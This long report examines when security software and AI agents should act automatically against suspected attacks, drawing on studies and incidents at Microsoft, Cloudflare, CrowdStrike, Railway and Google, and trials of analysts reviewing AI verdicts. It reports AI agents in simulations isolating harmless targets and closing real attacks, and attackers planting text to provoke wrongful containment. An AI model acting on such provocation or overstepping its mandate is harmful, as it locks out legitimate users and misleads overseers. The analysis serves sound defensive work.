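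Engineers can calibrate an alert's score by checking what share of past alerts with similar scores were real attacks. If 6% of the alerts that scored around 0.8 were real attacks, the software should treat a score of 0.8 as a 6% chance of an attack.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) combined calibration with the threshold rule. They counted a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. On a public dataset of network traffic, one of their classifiers missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms with the usual 50% threshold. With calibrated probabilities and the 9% threshold, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms, which reduced the weighted total of errors by 93%.

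The result shows that a default cut-off can be badly matched to the consequences of errors, but it supports automatic action only indirectly. The software determined whether an alert went to an analyst, and passing one on wrongly wastes some of the analyst's time. Wrongly blocking someone does more harm, so the threshold for automatic blocking would be higher. The study also used fixed rules in place of analysts, and attacks are far more common in its dataset than on a working network.

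Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because they considered the model's predictions uncertain in that range. At these costs, the rule has no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates all of those alerts.

A company might instead set a limit on errors, for example that software may act wrongly on no more than 5% of alerts. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that software can meet such a limit by never acting. It can also meet the limit by acting on 5% of alerts and getting every one wrong. The share of all alerts with a wrong action is

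share acted on × share of those actions that are wrong

so Li adds a minimum for the first factor. If the software must act on at least half of all alerts, a 5% limit means that at most 10% of its actions can be wrong.

Li tested error limits on language models that named the type of attack behind an alert, which determines the right response. The measured error stayed within the limit in about 90% of configurations. The underlying guarantee assumes that new alerts resemble those used for calibration, but attackers can break this assumption by changing their methods.

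### Acting in steps

Software can also wait another half-minute for more evidence. Choosing the best moment to act as evidence arrives is an optimal stopping problem, as is deciding when to accept an offer on a house. Hammar and Stadler (2021) treated network defence as a problem of this kind in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*.

The software counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts every 30 seconds and updates the probability that an intruder is present. It can take three actions, but only in order. It first revokes user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, then blocks addresses the detection system has flagged, and finally closes the gateway to all outside traffic, including customers.

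Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy has a threshold for each action, and that the thresholds never fall as the software works through the list. Their proof assumes, roughly, that higher counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Closing the gateway therefore requires at least as much certainty as revoking certificates.

For example, suppose the probability of an intrusion starts at 1%, and the alerts in each half-minute are ten times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise. The probability rises to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%. With thresholds of 5%, 40% and 90%, the software would take one action after each half-minute, closing the gateway after 90 seconds.

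This calculation treats each half-minute batch of alerts as independent evidence. If the company's own scan for weaknesses runs for 90 seconds, all three batches have the same harmless cause, and the software closes the gateway anyway.

The researchers built a virtual copy of a network with 31 components and three kinds of attacker. Revoking certificates was enough to stop the novice, who guessed passwords noisily. Only closing the gateway could stop the expert, whose alerts mostly looked like those on an ordinary day. The most disruptive action was therefore needed where the evidence was weakest, and no choice of thresholds can remove that conflict.

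### One fault, thousands of lockouts

The threshold rule applies to one alert at a time, but mistakes often share a cause. If a software update makes 5,000 laptops behave in an unfamiliar way on the same morning, a detector that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about them all.

An average error rate doesn't show the risk of many mistakes happening at once. If software takes 10,000 actions a year and 1% are wrong, the 100 mistakes could come at about two a week, which a help desk would barely notice, or all on one Monday morning.

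Costs also grow faster than the number of mistakes. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 when someone releases it soon afterwards, 5,000 wrongful isolations would cost $2.5 million at that rate. But a help desk that can release 100 laptops an hour would need 50 hours to release them all, and by then the company may have missed deliveries or closed its call centre.

A cap on simultaneous actions limits this loss. If software can isolate only 20 laptops an hour without approval, the faulty update costs about $10,000 in the first hour. But a fast-spreading attack can also hit thousands of laptops at once, so the cap may stop the defence when the company needs it most. The software should therefore call in a person as soon as it reaches the cap.

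Some systems and accounts are too important for software to disable without a person's approval, such as the payment server, the servers that translate internet names into addresses, and the accounts that administrators need to reverse a mistake. Exempting them from severe actions prevents the worst accidents, but it also gives attackers a reason to target them. A company can reduce that risk by letting software take milder actions on them and keeping a person on call to decide on severe ones.

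Automatic expiry protects people whose lockout nobody has noticed. Without it, an employee wrongly isolated while working late on a Friday could stay locked out until Monday, whereas a four-hour expiry would limit the harm. If the alert was true, however, expiry also reconnects the attacker, so it works best where somebody is sure to review the case before the time runs out.

Actions that software takes before a person has looked must be quick to reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that can take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a session. It needs a person's permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. For every action, it must also write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. Before acting, it tests the command on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working name server. The test cannot catch problems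 that involve dependencies missing from the copy.

Context can prevent some mistakes. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts a safety concept from self-driving cars, describes a hypothetical case in which software detects mass file renaming on an important server, classifies it as ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation interrupts a service for customers. The paper proposes withdrawing the software's authority when it has no information about planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending its authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of system.

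Requiring two signs helps only if they have different causes. If each appears independently in 1 in 1,000 harmless events, both appear in 1 in a million. But a migration could cause mass renaming and unusually heavy disk activity at the same time, so a rule that required both would still fire.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's Defender security suite includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says the feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident and identifies the machines and accounts an attacker is using. It can then block traffic to and from a device, disable an account, or stop a suspicious account from reaching protected machines while leaving the account active.

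Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment, and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors on real production data. Under the threshold rule, a 99% probability justifies acting unless a mistake would do more than 99 times as much harm as the delay, so even the payment server would easily qualify for containment.

That conclusion holds only if the figure applies to the particular case, and an average across customers may overstate precision for a company that attackers rarely target. Microsoft's own software and experts classify the positives as true or false. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the feature misses, and even with a 1% error rate, many errors could occur on the same day.

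To guard against bad detectors, Microsoft first runs new ones in audit mode, which lets engineers see what a detector would have done, and then releases them in stages. Customers can reverse every action.

A newer action, isolating a whole device, is still in preview. Microsoft limits it to workstations, so it does not touch servers, and the isolation ends automatically after a time. The company describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling business, in which a user opened a malicious file:

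| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | The software decides to isolate the device |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | The device is off the network |

The whole process took 128 seconds, including 102 spent weighing the evidence. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity and argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials. That account is plausible, but it describes a single success that the vendor chose to publish, and nobody can know how quickly an analyst would have reacted.

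Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automated responses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. For a group of devices, they can choose full automation, no automated response, or one of three settings that require approval for some or all repairs. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. To turn off automatic attack disruption, a customer must open a support case and briefly explain why. The customer will still receive the alerts.

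That default favours speed. It also means that a company may already have software that can disable its employees' accounts, even if nobody there has ever discussed the matter.

### Does speed justify autonomy?

Supporters of autonomous defence argue that people are now too slow. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for AI that detects and repairs threats at "machine speed". Attackers can prepare faster than before. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents wrote more than 40 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) at a computing cost of roughly $30 to $50 per scenario.

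An alert left for a person can also wait indefinitely. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of security alerts were never investigated. The survey comes from Dropzone AI, which sells a remedy, but independent research finds unread alerts often enough to make the point credible. If nobody would look at an alert, D is the whole damage from the attack, and the case becomes very strong for an automatic response that does little harm if the alert is false.

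The opposing argument is that a quick verdict can be wrong. In Canale's simulation of 73 attacks, automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert. It also cut reviews from 76 a day to six. But automatic containment stopped only 17 attacks, while human reviewers stopped 32, and two of its 16 actions a day targeted harmless activity. One such action isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

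In this design, the model could also close alerts it judged benign, and it closed some that were real attacks, so the drop from 32 to 17 is not really an argument against acting quickly. A company could let software contain the clear cases and leave every dismissal to a person. This would keep much of the speed without missing those attacks, though people would have more alerts to review. Canale did not test that arrangement.

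Barnes's own experiment examined whether AI agents know when to hold back. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. They could search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset users. According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but they hit harmless targets as well:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action, of 15 |
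|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Barnes concludes that the models struggled with restraint rather than detection. The most cautious model made the fewest mistakes, but it took no containment action in more than a third of the incidents, all of which were real attacks. The scoring did not penalise a failure to contain the attacker. The test design may have encouraged action, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the figures are better evidence of a problem to test for than of how today's agents behave.

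The two sides are often talking about different actions. The argument from speed is persuasive for brief, reversible steps against a single user or machine, because with a threshold of 1% or 2%, software can be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. For a step that stops a whole service, C is so large that saving a few minutes rarely justifies acting on a doubtful verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites research that makes a similar distinction, in which autonomous agents can contain threats quickly but irreversible actions need explicit authorisation, logs and a clear way to escalate to a person.

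A company can measure its own p before it lets the software act, by running it in audit mode and having analysts judge each action it would have taken. If none of 300 proposed actions is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Such a trial would reveal little about correlated faults, because the effects of a future bad update cannot be predicted from a month without one.

### Provoked responses

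An attacker can cause false alerts on purpose, which the threshold rule does not account for. If software reliably blocks anyone whose activity looks hostile, an attacker who can make legitimate users look hostile can get them blocked. Those wrongful blocks are then actual denial-of-service attacks, which is how Lee and colleagues' penalty counts every wrongful block.

An error rate measured in ordinary conditions does not cover an adversary who slightly alters the records of harmless activity. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this problem formally and proves that, in ordinary conditions, an extra check before disruptive actions cannot increase the number of wrongful ones. How much the check helps against an adversary depends on whether the adversary can also influence the evidence that the check uses.

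Text that an attacker can write, such as an email, should count for less than evidence from a source the attacker does not control. In Barnes's test, the models looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Barnes expects attackers to plant misleading text to provoke wrongful containment.

The choice of response matters too. If software disables an account after suspicious sign-in attempts, anyone who can imitate such attempts can lock out its owner. If it asks for a second factor instead, the owner can usually provide one and carry on working.

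## What has happened when automated defences were wrong?

According to published accounts, wrong automatic actions mostly came from a bad update, a rule that matched too much or faulty data. None of the reported causes was a model that had learned normal behaviour incorrectly, although Google has explained too little about its own cases to rule that out. Once somebody had found the fault, stopping it often took minutes, while repairing the damage took hours or days.

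### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

Entra ID is the Microsoft service that many organisations use to check sign-ins. In April 2025, it wrongly rated an unknown number of users as high-risk because their passwords had supposedly leaked, and many of them could no longer sign in. In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator describes losing access to Microsoft Teams on a Saturday morning.

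The alerts looked false from the start. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), affected accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else. One administrator had about half a dozen blocked users who had little in common. All of them used a second login factor, and none had a suspicious sign-in. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also affected people who sign in without a password.

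Administrators blamed a new Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation, which they took to be a detector of leaked passwords. It had appeared in the first administrator's system at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April. At 05:01, it cancelled the account's refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in without entering the password again.

Microsoft, however, told customers that on 18 April it had discovered it was storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, where it should have kept only information about them. It said that cancelling those tokens as a precaution had "inadvertently generated" alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the alerts were inadvertent.

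Microsoft's explanation is the better supported of the two, and it fits the administrator's log. The log shows the new application cancelling tokens, which Microsoft says it was trying to do, so Microsoft may have used the application for that purpose. But Microsoft says the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day after the log entry. Microsoft may have given the wrong date, since the time of day matches.

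The lockouts probably also depended on the customers' own settings. Microsoft quoted one customer an error code that Entra uses when an organisation's access policy blocks a sign-in. Many organisations have set Entra to block high-risk users automatically, which is sensible if the risk rating is right.

The first administrator got back in by resetting the password, and others could mark their users as safe. Finding out what had happened was harder, because Microsoft's service health page showed no Entra problem and its support staff told one customer that a regional outage was the cause. A clean-up procedure had sent false information to the alert system, so a better detector of leaked passwords would not have prevented the error.

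### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, part of Cloudflare's network gave every visitor to its customers' websites a bot score of zero, below the score of 1 that normally marks traffic as almost certainly automated. A website that blocked scores below 30, for example, would have turned away all its human visitors.

The model had not assessed those visitors. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the problem to the model's "feature file", a list of the traits used to assess a request. Software rebuilds this file from a database every few minutes and sends it to machines across the network so the model can keep up with new bots.

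At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query that built the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned columns from a second database, which filled the file with duplicates. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but also that it grew from its normal 60 or so features to more than 200, which would be more than triple.

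The proxy, the software that passes requests on to websites, had room for only 200 features. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of it to a new one, and the two versions failed differently:

- **The new proxy** stopped with an error, so visitors saw an error page.
- **The old proxy** kept running without usable scores and recorded zero for everyone. Customers who blocked bots turned away real people, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

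The engineers then suspected an attack, which was also a false positive. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster in stages, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network therefore recovered and failed again, which looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both.

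Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline. The company stopped producing bad files at 14:24 and had distributed a good one by 14:30, which ended most of the disruption after about three hours. The remaining problems lasted until 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, also observed that requests failed when Cloudflare's bot management tried to evaluate them.

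Meanwhile, most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare check that visitors are human, which had also failed. A customer who realised that a bot rule was blocking real visitors might therefore have been unable to switch it off.

The fault lay in the data sent to the model and in the lack of a check before it spread. Cloudflare has promised to treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users, and to add more switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

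### McAfee and CrowdStrike

Security companies have had trouble with fast updates for much longer. On 21 April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software began identifying svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. It quarantined the file on computers with one version of Windows XP. The computers then shut down, some with a "blue screen", as Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* describes.

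Early estimates of the number of machines affected started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. McAfee's first statement described "moderate to significant performance issues", which understated the problem, since affected computers would not stay on.

The cause was a bad signature in a routine update. McAfee soon withdrew the update and issued a corrected one, and US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an official US alert, told organisations to install the new version before scanning anything. But many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central management tool. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that this tool seems to have spread the bad signature faster. The tool could not remove it afterwards because the affected computers lost their network connection. Staff presumably had to repair those machines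 one at a time.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection content to its sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input values, but the content required a 21st. The sensor tried to read the missing value and crashed the computer. This was not a false positive, since the software did not mistake anything for an attack, but it shows how widely security content can spread without review by the organisations that receive it.

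CrowdStrike had a program to check such content, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, and it approved the content. Nobody had tested content that used the 21st input. The update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many were running again within hours, but it took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of the sensors to come back online, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports.

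### Dartmouth's medical school, 2021

A wrong inference from logs can also harm people without any automated response. In the 2020–21 academic year, students at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine took remote exams on locked computers and had to keep a second device nearby. Officials saw activity on Canvas, the course materials website, during exams and inferred that students were using the second device to look up answers.

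The school then reviewed every exam that first- and second-year students had taken since the previous autumn, a reporter told New Hampshire Public Radio. It accused 17 students of cheating. One of them, Sirey Zhang, was on spring break when the accusation arrived by email, according to The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021).

Because people rather than a model drew this inference, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 302* includes the case but calls it borderline. The data was collected automatically, though, and the logs did not reliably distinguish a student opening a page from the background traffic a device can send to Canvas while nobody is touching it. When the school dropped one of the cases, administrators conceded that "automated Canvas processes" had probably created the records, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

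Searching a whole year of logs made such mistakes more likely. Suppose the school examined 2,000 exam sittings, and background traffic looked like cheating in 1% of them. Twenty sittings would then look suspicious even if every student was honest. Each case might seem convincing to an official who did not consider how many sittings had been searched.

The school at first dismissed seven of the 17 cases. After national press coverage, it dismissed the rest, according to the digital rights group EFF (2021), and cleared the students' transcripts. Zhang was accused in March, and the school had dropped all the charges by August. The students spent weeks or months under suspicion of misconduct that could have ended their medical careers, whereas a locked account can take minutes to restore.

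### Railway's two outages, 2026

Railway, a cloud company that hosts other firms' software and databases, was responsible for one wrong automatic action in 2026 and suffered from another.

In February, engineers at Railway found that some customers were getting around the platform's defences against fraud and abuse. They wrote new rules to recognise abusive programs, but these also matched legitimate ones, including databases. The enforcement system stopped these programs and prevented them from restarting. About 3% of the services on the platform became unreachable, while Railway's dashboard still showed some of them as active.

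Over (2026), in *Incident Report*, gives the timeline for 11 February:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 | Engineers start a dry run, which flags programs without stopping them |
| 14:33 | The rules go live in stages |
| 14:47 | Engineers notice programs shutting down |
| 14:56 | They reverse the change |
| 18:31 | All affected programs have recovered |

Reversing the rules took nine minutes, but service did not fully recover until almost four hours after the rules went live. One affected customer was Atuin, a small service that synchronises programmers' command histories between computers, which had moved to Railway only two months earlier. It was down for about two hours, its longest outage in roughly five years (Atuin, 2026).

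Railway had taken the usual precautions. Over writes that the system passed extensive tests on a separate copy of the platform, and that the dry run on live customers, Railway's equivalent of Microsoft's audit mode, appeared to identify abuse correctly. The dry run's failure is troubling, but it lasted less than two hours, and Over does not explain why the legitimate programs went unnoticed. Railway now plans to test against a wider range of common programs, observe new rules for longer, and protect known legitimate types of program from enforcement.

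The second outage began on 19 May, when an automated action at Google Cloud suspended the account on which Railway ran much of its own system. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google suspended the account incorrectly, as part of an action against many accounts. Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

That did not restart Railway's disks, computers or network connections, which each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. It also affected customers' programs that Railway ran on its own machines and on Amazon's cloud, because the directory needed to find them was on Google's. Once cached copies of the directory expired, those programs were still running but nobody could reach them.

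Railway's approximately 3 million users could not even retrieve their database backups, because the dashboard and programming interface were both offline, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). During the recovery from this automatic suspension, Railway's systems sent so many repeated requests to the code-hosting site GitHub that GitHub automatically began to limit them, which temporarily blocked logins and new software builds.

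It is less clear what Google's system inferred about Railway. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that Google had identified a surge of abuse across many accounts, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users. Khanduri and De Arkland say Google contacted no individual customers before the suspension. In its public guidance, Google Cloud says it notifies customers affected by abuse and tries not to disrupt their critical work.

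InfoQ noted at the time that Google had published no explanation. Google restored the account quickly, which suggests that it also regarded the suspension as a mistake, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model, a rule or an employee's decision caused it. Railway accepts responsibility for letting so much depend on a single account.

### Google accounts and blogs, 2026

Individuals usually have less influence over a provider than a company that spends millions with it. On 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. Google told him in a notice that a bot had created or used the account along with several others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026).

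Dunnagan had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and other developers feared they could lose their email and photos by using it. Google denied any connection. *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (IANS, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, blamed "automated account security signals". Dunnagan later said that he seemed to have triggered fraud detection by activating a gift linked to a trial after the account had been inactive for a long time. If he is right, the case resembles the false positives that baselines produce when someone returns to an old account and does something new. But Google has not said which signals it used or whether a model combined them.

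Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part", according to Sharma (2026) in *A Google account ban just went viral*. Sharma points out that millions of people saw Dunnagan's post and that Dunnagan had direct contact with a Google DeepMind employee, whereas most people have only an appeal form. The one-day wait was therefore probably not typical. Google says that suspension does not delete data immediately, but TechSpot reports that some users disputed this, saying files and emails were missing when they got their accounts back.

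The company is now letting more suspended users verify themselves by text message, which Pichai said would take seconds. This is sensible if the software's decisions are often uncertain, because a legitimate user can correct the mistake without waiting for a reviewer. Requiring the code before disabling the account would have been better still.

A second complaint spread at the same time. The developer Ed Andersen said that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. Sharma notes that Andersen did not claim to have lost his whole Google account, a distinction that disappeared as the story spread.

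Google had made a larger mistake in August, when automated systems labelled hundreds of sites on Blogger, its blogging service, as malicious and locked them. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reports that Google attributed this to a bug and advised owners to request reviews and not to move their content elsewhere. Google was restoring the sites by 6 August, according to *Google Restores Blogger Sites After Malware False Positives* (Ofonagoro, 2026). "Bug" could refer to many kinds of fault, such as a bad rule or faulty data.

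### AI agents

None of these incidents involved an AI agent that decided by itself to contain a threat, but such agents are on sale. In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber released one that contains what it classifies as high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

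The lack of public cases is weak evidence that these agents are safe. The products are new, and an agent that wrongly locks one employee's account would rarely make the news. AI models took wrong containment actions in both Barnes's and Canale's simulations, so something similar has probably happened at a real company.

### Causes and missing cases

| Case | Wrong conclusion | Time to reverse | Where the fault lay |
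|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | A Windows file was a virus | Quick fix for the update; repairs took longer | Rule (a signature) |
| Dartmouth, 2021 | Background traffic was cheating | Up to several months | People's reading of the logs |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None; the computers crashed | Ten days for about 99% of sensors | Delivery of an untested update |
| Microsoft Entra, 2025 | Users' passwords had leaked | Until a password reset or an administrator's correction | Data (false alerts from a clean-up procedure) |
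| Cloudflare, 2025 | Every visitor was a bot | Three hours for most traffic, under six for all | Data, and its delivery without a check |
| Railway, February 2026 | Legitimate programs were abusive | Four hours | Rule |
| Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026 | Apparently, that Railway's account was involved in abuse | Minutes for the account, eight hours for services | Not disclosed |
| Blogger, August 2026 | Harmless blogs contained malware | Restoration under way by 6 August | A "bug" that Google did not specify |
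| Google account, November 2026 | A bot had created or used the account | Within a day | Security signals; model or rule not disclosed |

Five of the nine failures (McAfee, CrowdStrike, Entra, Cloudflare and the Railway rules) closely followed a deliberate change. A more accurate model would not have prevented any of them. Checking each change on a small group of machines first, and capping how many automatic actions could follow it, would have limited the damage in most of them. Railway did release its rules in stages, which may be why they reached only about 3% of services.

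Errors by models are less likely to enter the public record than other failures, so the record does not show that models are rarely at fault. A bad update hits thousands of customers at once, and the company has to explain what happened. A model that wrongly flags two people a week causes no outage, and each of them may think they are the only one affected. If an employer's security software locks one night worker out until morning, the only record may be a help-desk ticket.

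Companies also choose what to publish. Railway's policy is to share details of major outages, so a rule that stopped 20 customers' programs might never appear on its blog. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike have published detailed technical explanations, while Google's public statements about the Railway and Dunnagan cases give far less detail. Even the best post-mortems are written by the company that made the mistake. Outsiders can usually check only the timing and the visible symptoms, as ThousandEyes did for Cloudflare.

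This list includes no cases where an alert was wrongly dismissed. Even if someone discovers a break-in, investigators can connect it to a dismissed alert only if the company kept a record of that alert.

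## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but they miss more attacks when the machine has already classified the activity as harmless. In ordinary work, nobody knows which alerts were wrongly dismissed, so the best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately showed analysts wrong verdicts.

### A trial with planted errors

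In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away a password or opening malware). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The trial randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order without any AI. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it called malicious first. A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

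The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create errors. He created each false "not malicious" verdict by reversing the verdict on a phishing email and attaching an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind. Each queue contained one such email and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues.

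| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 48% | 54% |
| Phishing | Not malicious (false) | 17% | 46% |

A false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% to 46%. Because each analyst saw only one such email, the true increase could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points.

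False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to analysts' errors, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp them. But by the same calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise, so the trial was too small to rule out a fair amount of rubber-stamping.

Agreeing with the agent could be reasonable. Analysts earned four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious earned more on average only if the chance of phishing was above 20%. After the agent's "not malicious" verdict, that chance was 5%, so an analyst needed evidence about five times as likely to appear in a phishing email as in a harmless one to justify overruling it. Pay also depended on speed. In a company where a missed attack costs hundreds of times as much as a false alarm, analysts should overrule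 the agent on much weaker evidence, but the trial does not show whether they would.

The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. The aware group always saw the falsely cleared email after the first five, when they had already seen most of the phishing emails, while the control group could see it at any point. A comparison with the blind group would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono's published comparison of error rates covers only the aware and control groups.

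The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones. They were on emails the agent had judged correctly, whereas an agent's real mistakes probably involve more convincing phishing, which would fool more people too.

### Should anyone read what the agent has cleared?

Analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. The share of their "malicious" judgements that were correct rose from 42% to 100% when the agent made no errors, and to 88% when it made errors at the planted rates.

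Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to skipping harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only 11 of the 93 emails were phishing, so someone who read only those would find about 8.5 times as many phishing emails per email read. With the planted error rates and a queue in which 20% of emails were phishing, the gain fell to a factor of 3.1.

Bono concludes that the agent should close emails without human review if it classifies them as harmless. Microsoft's product already does this. He argues that analysts mostly agree with the agent about these emails, so reading them takes time and adds little protection.

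But the aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent misses one phishing email in five and nobody reads what it clears, analysts find about 70% of all phishing. If they read everything, they find about 81%, roughly the same share as the control group found, with far fewer false alarms.

The extra 11 points take a lot of analyst time. Judging by the average times in the trial, an analyst needs about 13 minutes to read the five flagged emails in a queue and finds 3.5 phishing emails among them. Reading the other 20 takes about 37 minutes and finds 0.54 more, which works out to more than an hour for each additional phishing email. That time may be well spent if it prevents a stolen password. The best agents in recent benchmarks missed about 3% of attacks. If an agent missed only 3% of phishing, and 12% of reported emails were phishing, each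 additional find would take about 14 hours.

Bono's result also supports a different conclusion, that companies should check cleared emails without letting the agent's verdict influence the check. Closing these emails unread saves time but removes even a weak check. A company could instead give a sample to analysts who cannot see the verdict, or plant phishing emails to measure how many the whole process misses. Always hiding the verdict from everyone would be a poor solution, because the control group wrongly condemned 35% of ordinary harmless emails.

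### Reuse in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied reviewers in more natural conditions, but without known correct answers to judge them against. They spent 14 months in a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts and built an assistant called the Companion. It searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report on each alert. Its tools can only read data, so it cannot lock an account or close a ticket by mistake.

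Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused some or all of its draft on 98 tickets (91%), and left the text unchanged on 35 of those. They agreed with its verdict on 67% of tickets and kept its recommendation on 69%.

On seven tickets, the Companion labelled the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. One of these was a clear error by the Companion. The alert linked to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the draft described that malware as if it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

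Banstola and colleagues write that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The changed verdicts are good evidence that analysts read the drafts, but nearly all the changes went in one direction, as these counts derived from the paper show:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
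| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts never overturned any of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts. These verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but no independent analyst re-examined them. If the Companion had wrongly cleared an attack and the analyst had agreed, the ticket would look the same as the others in the first row.

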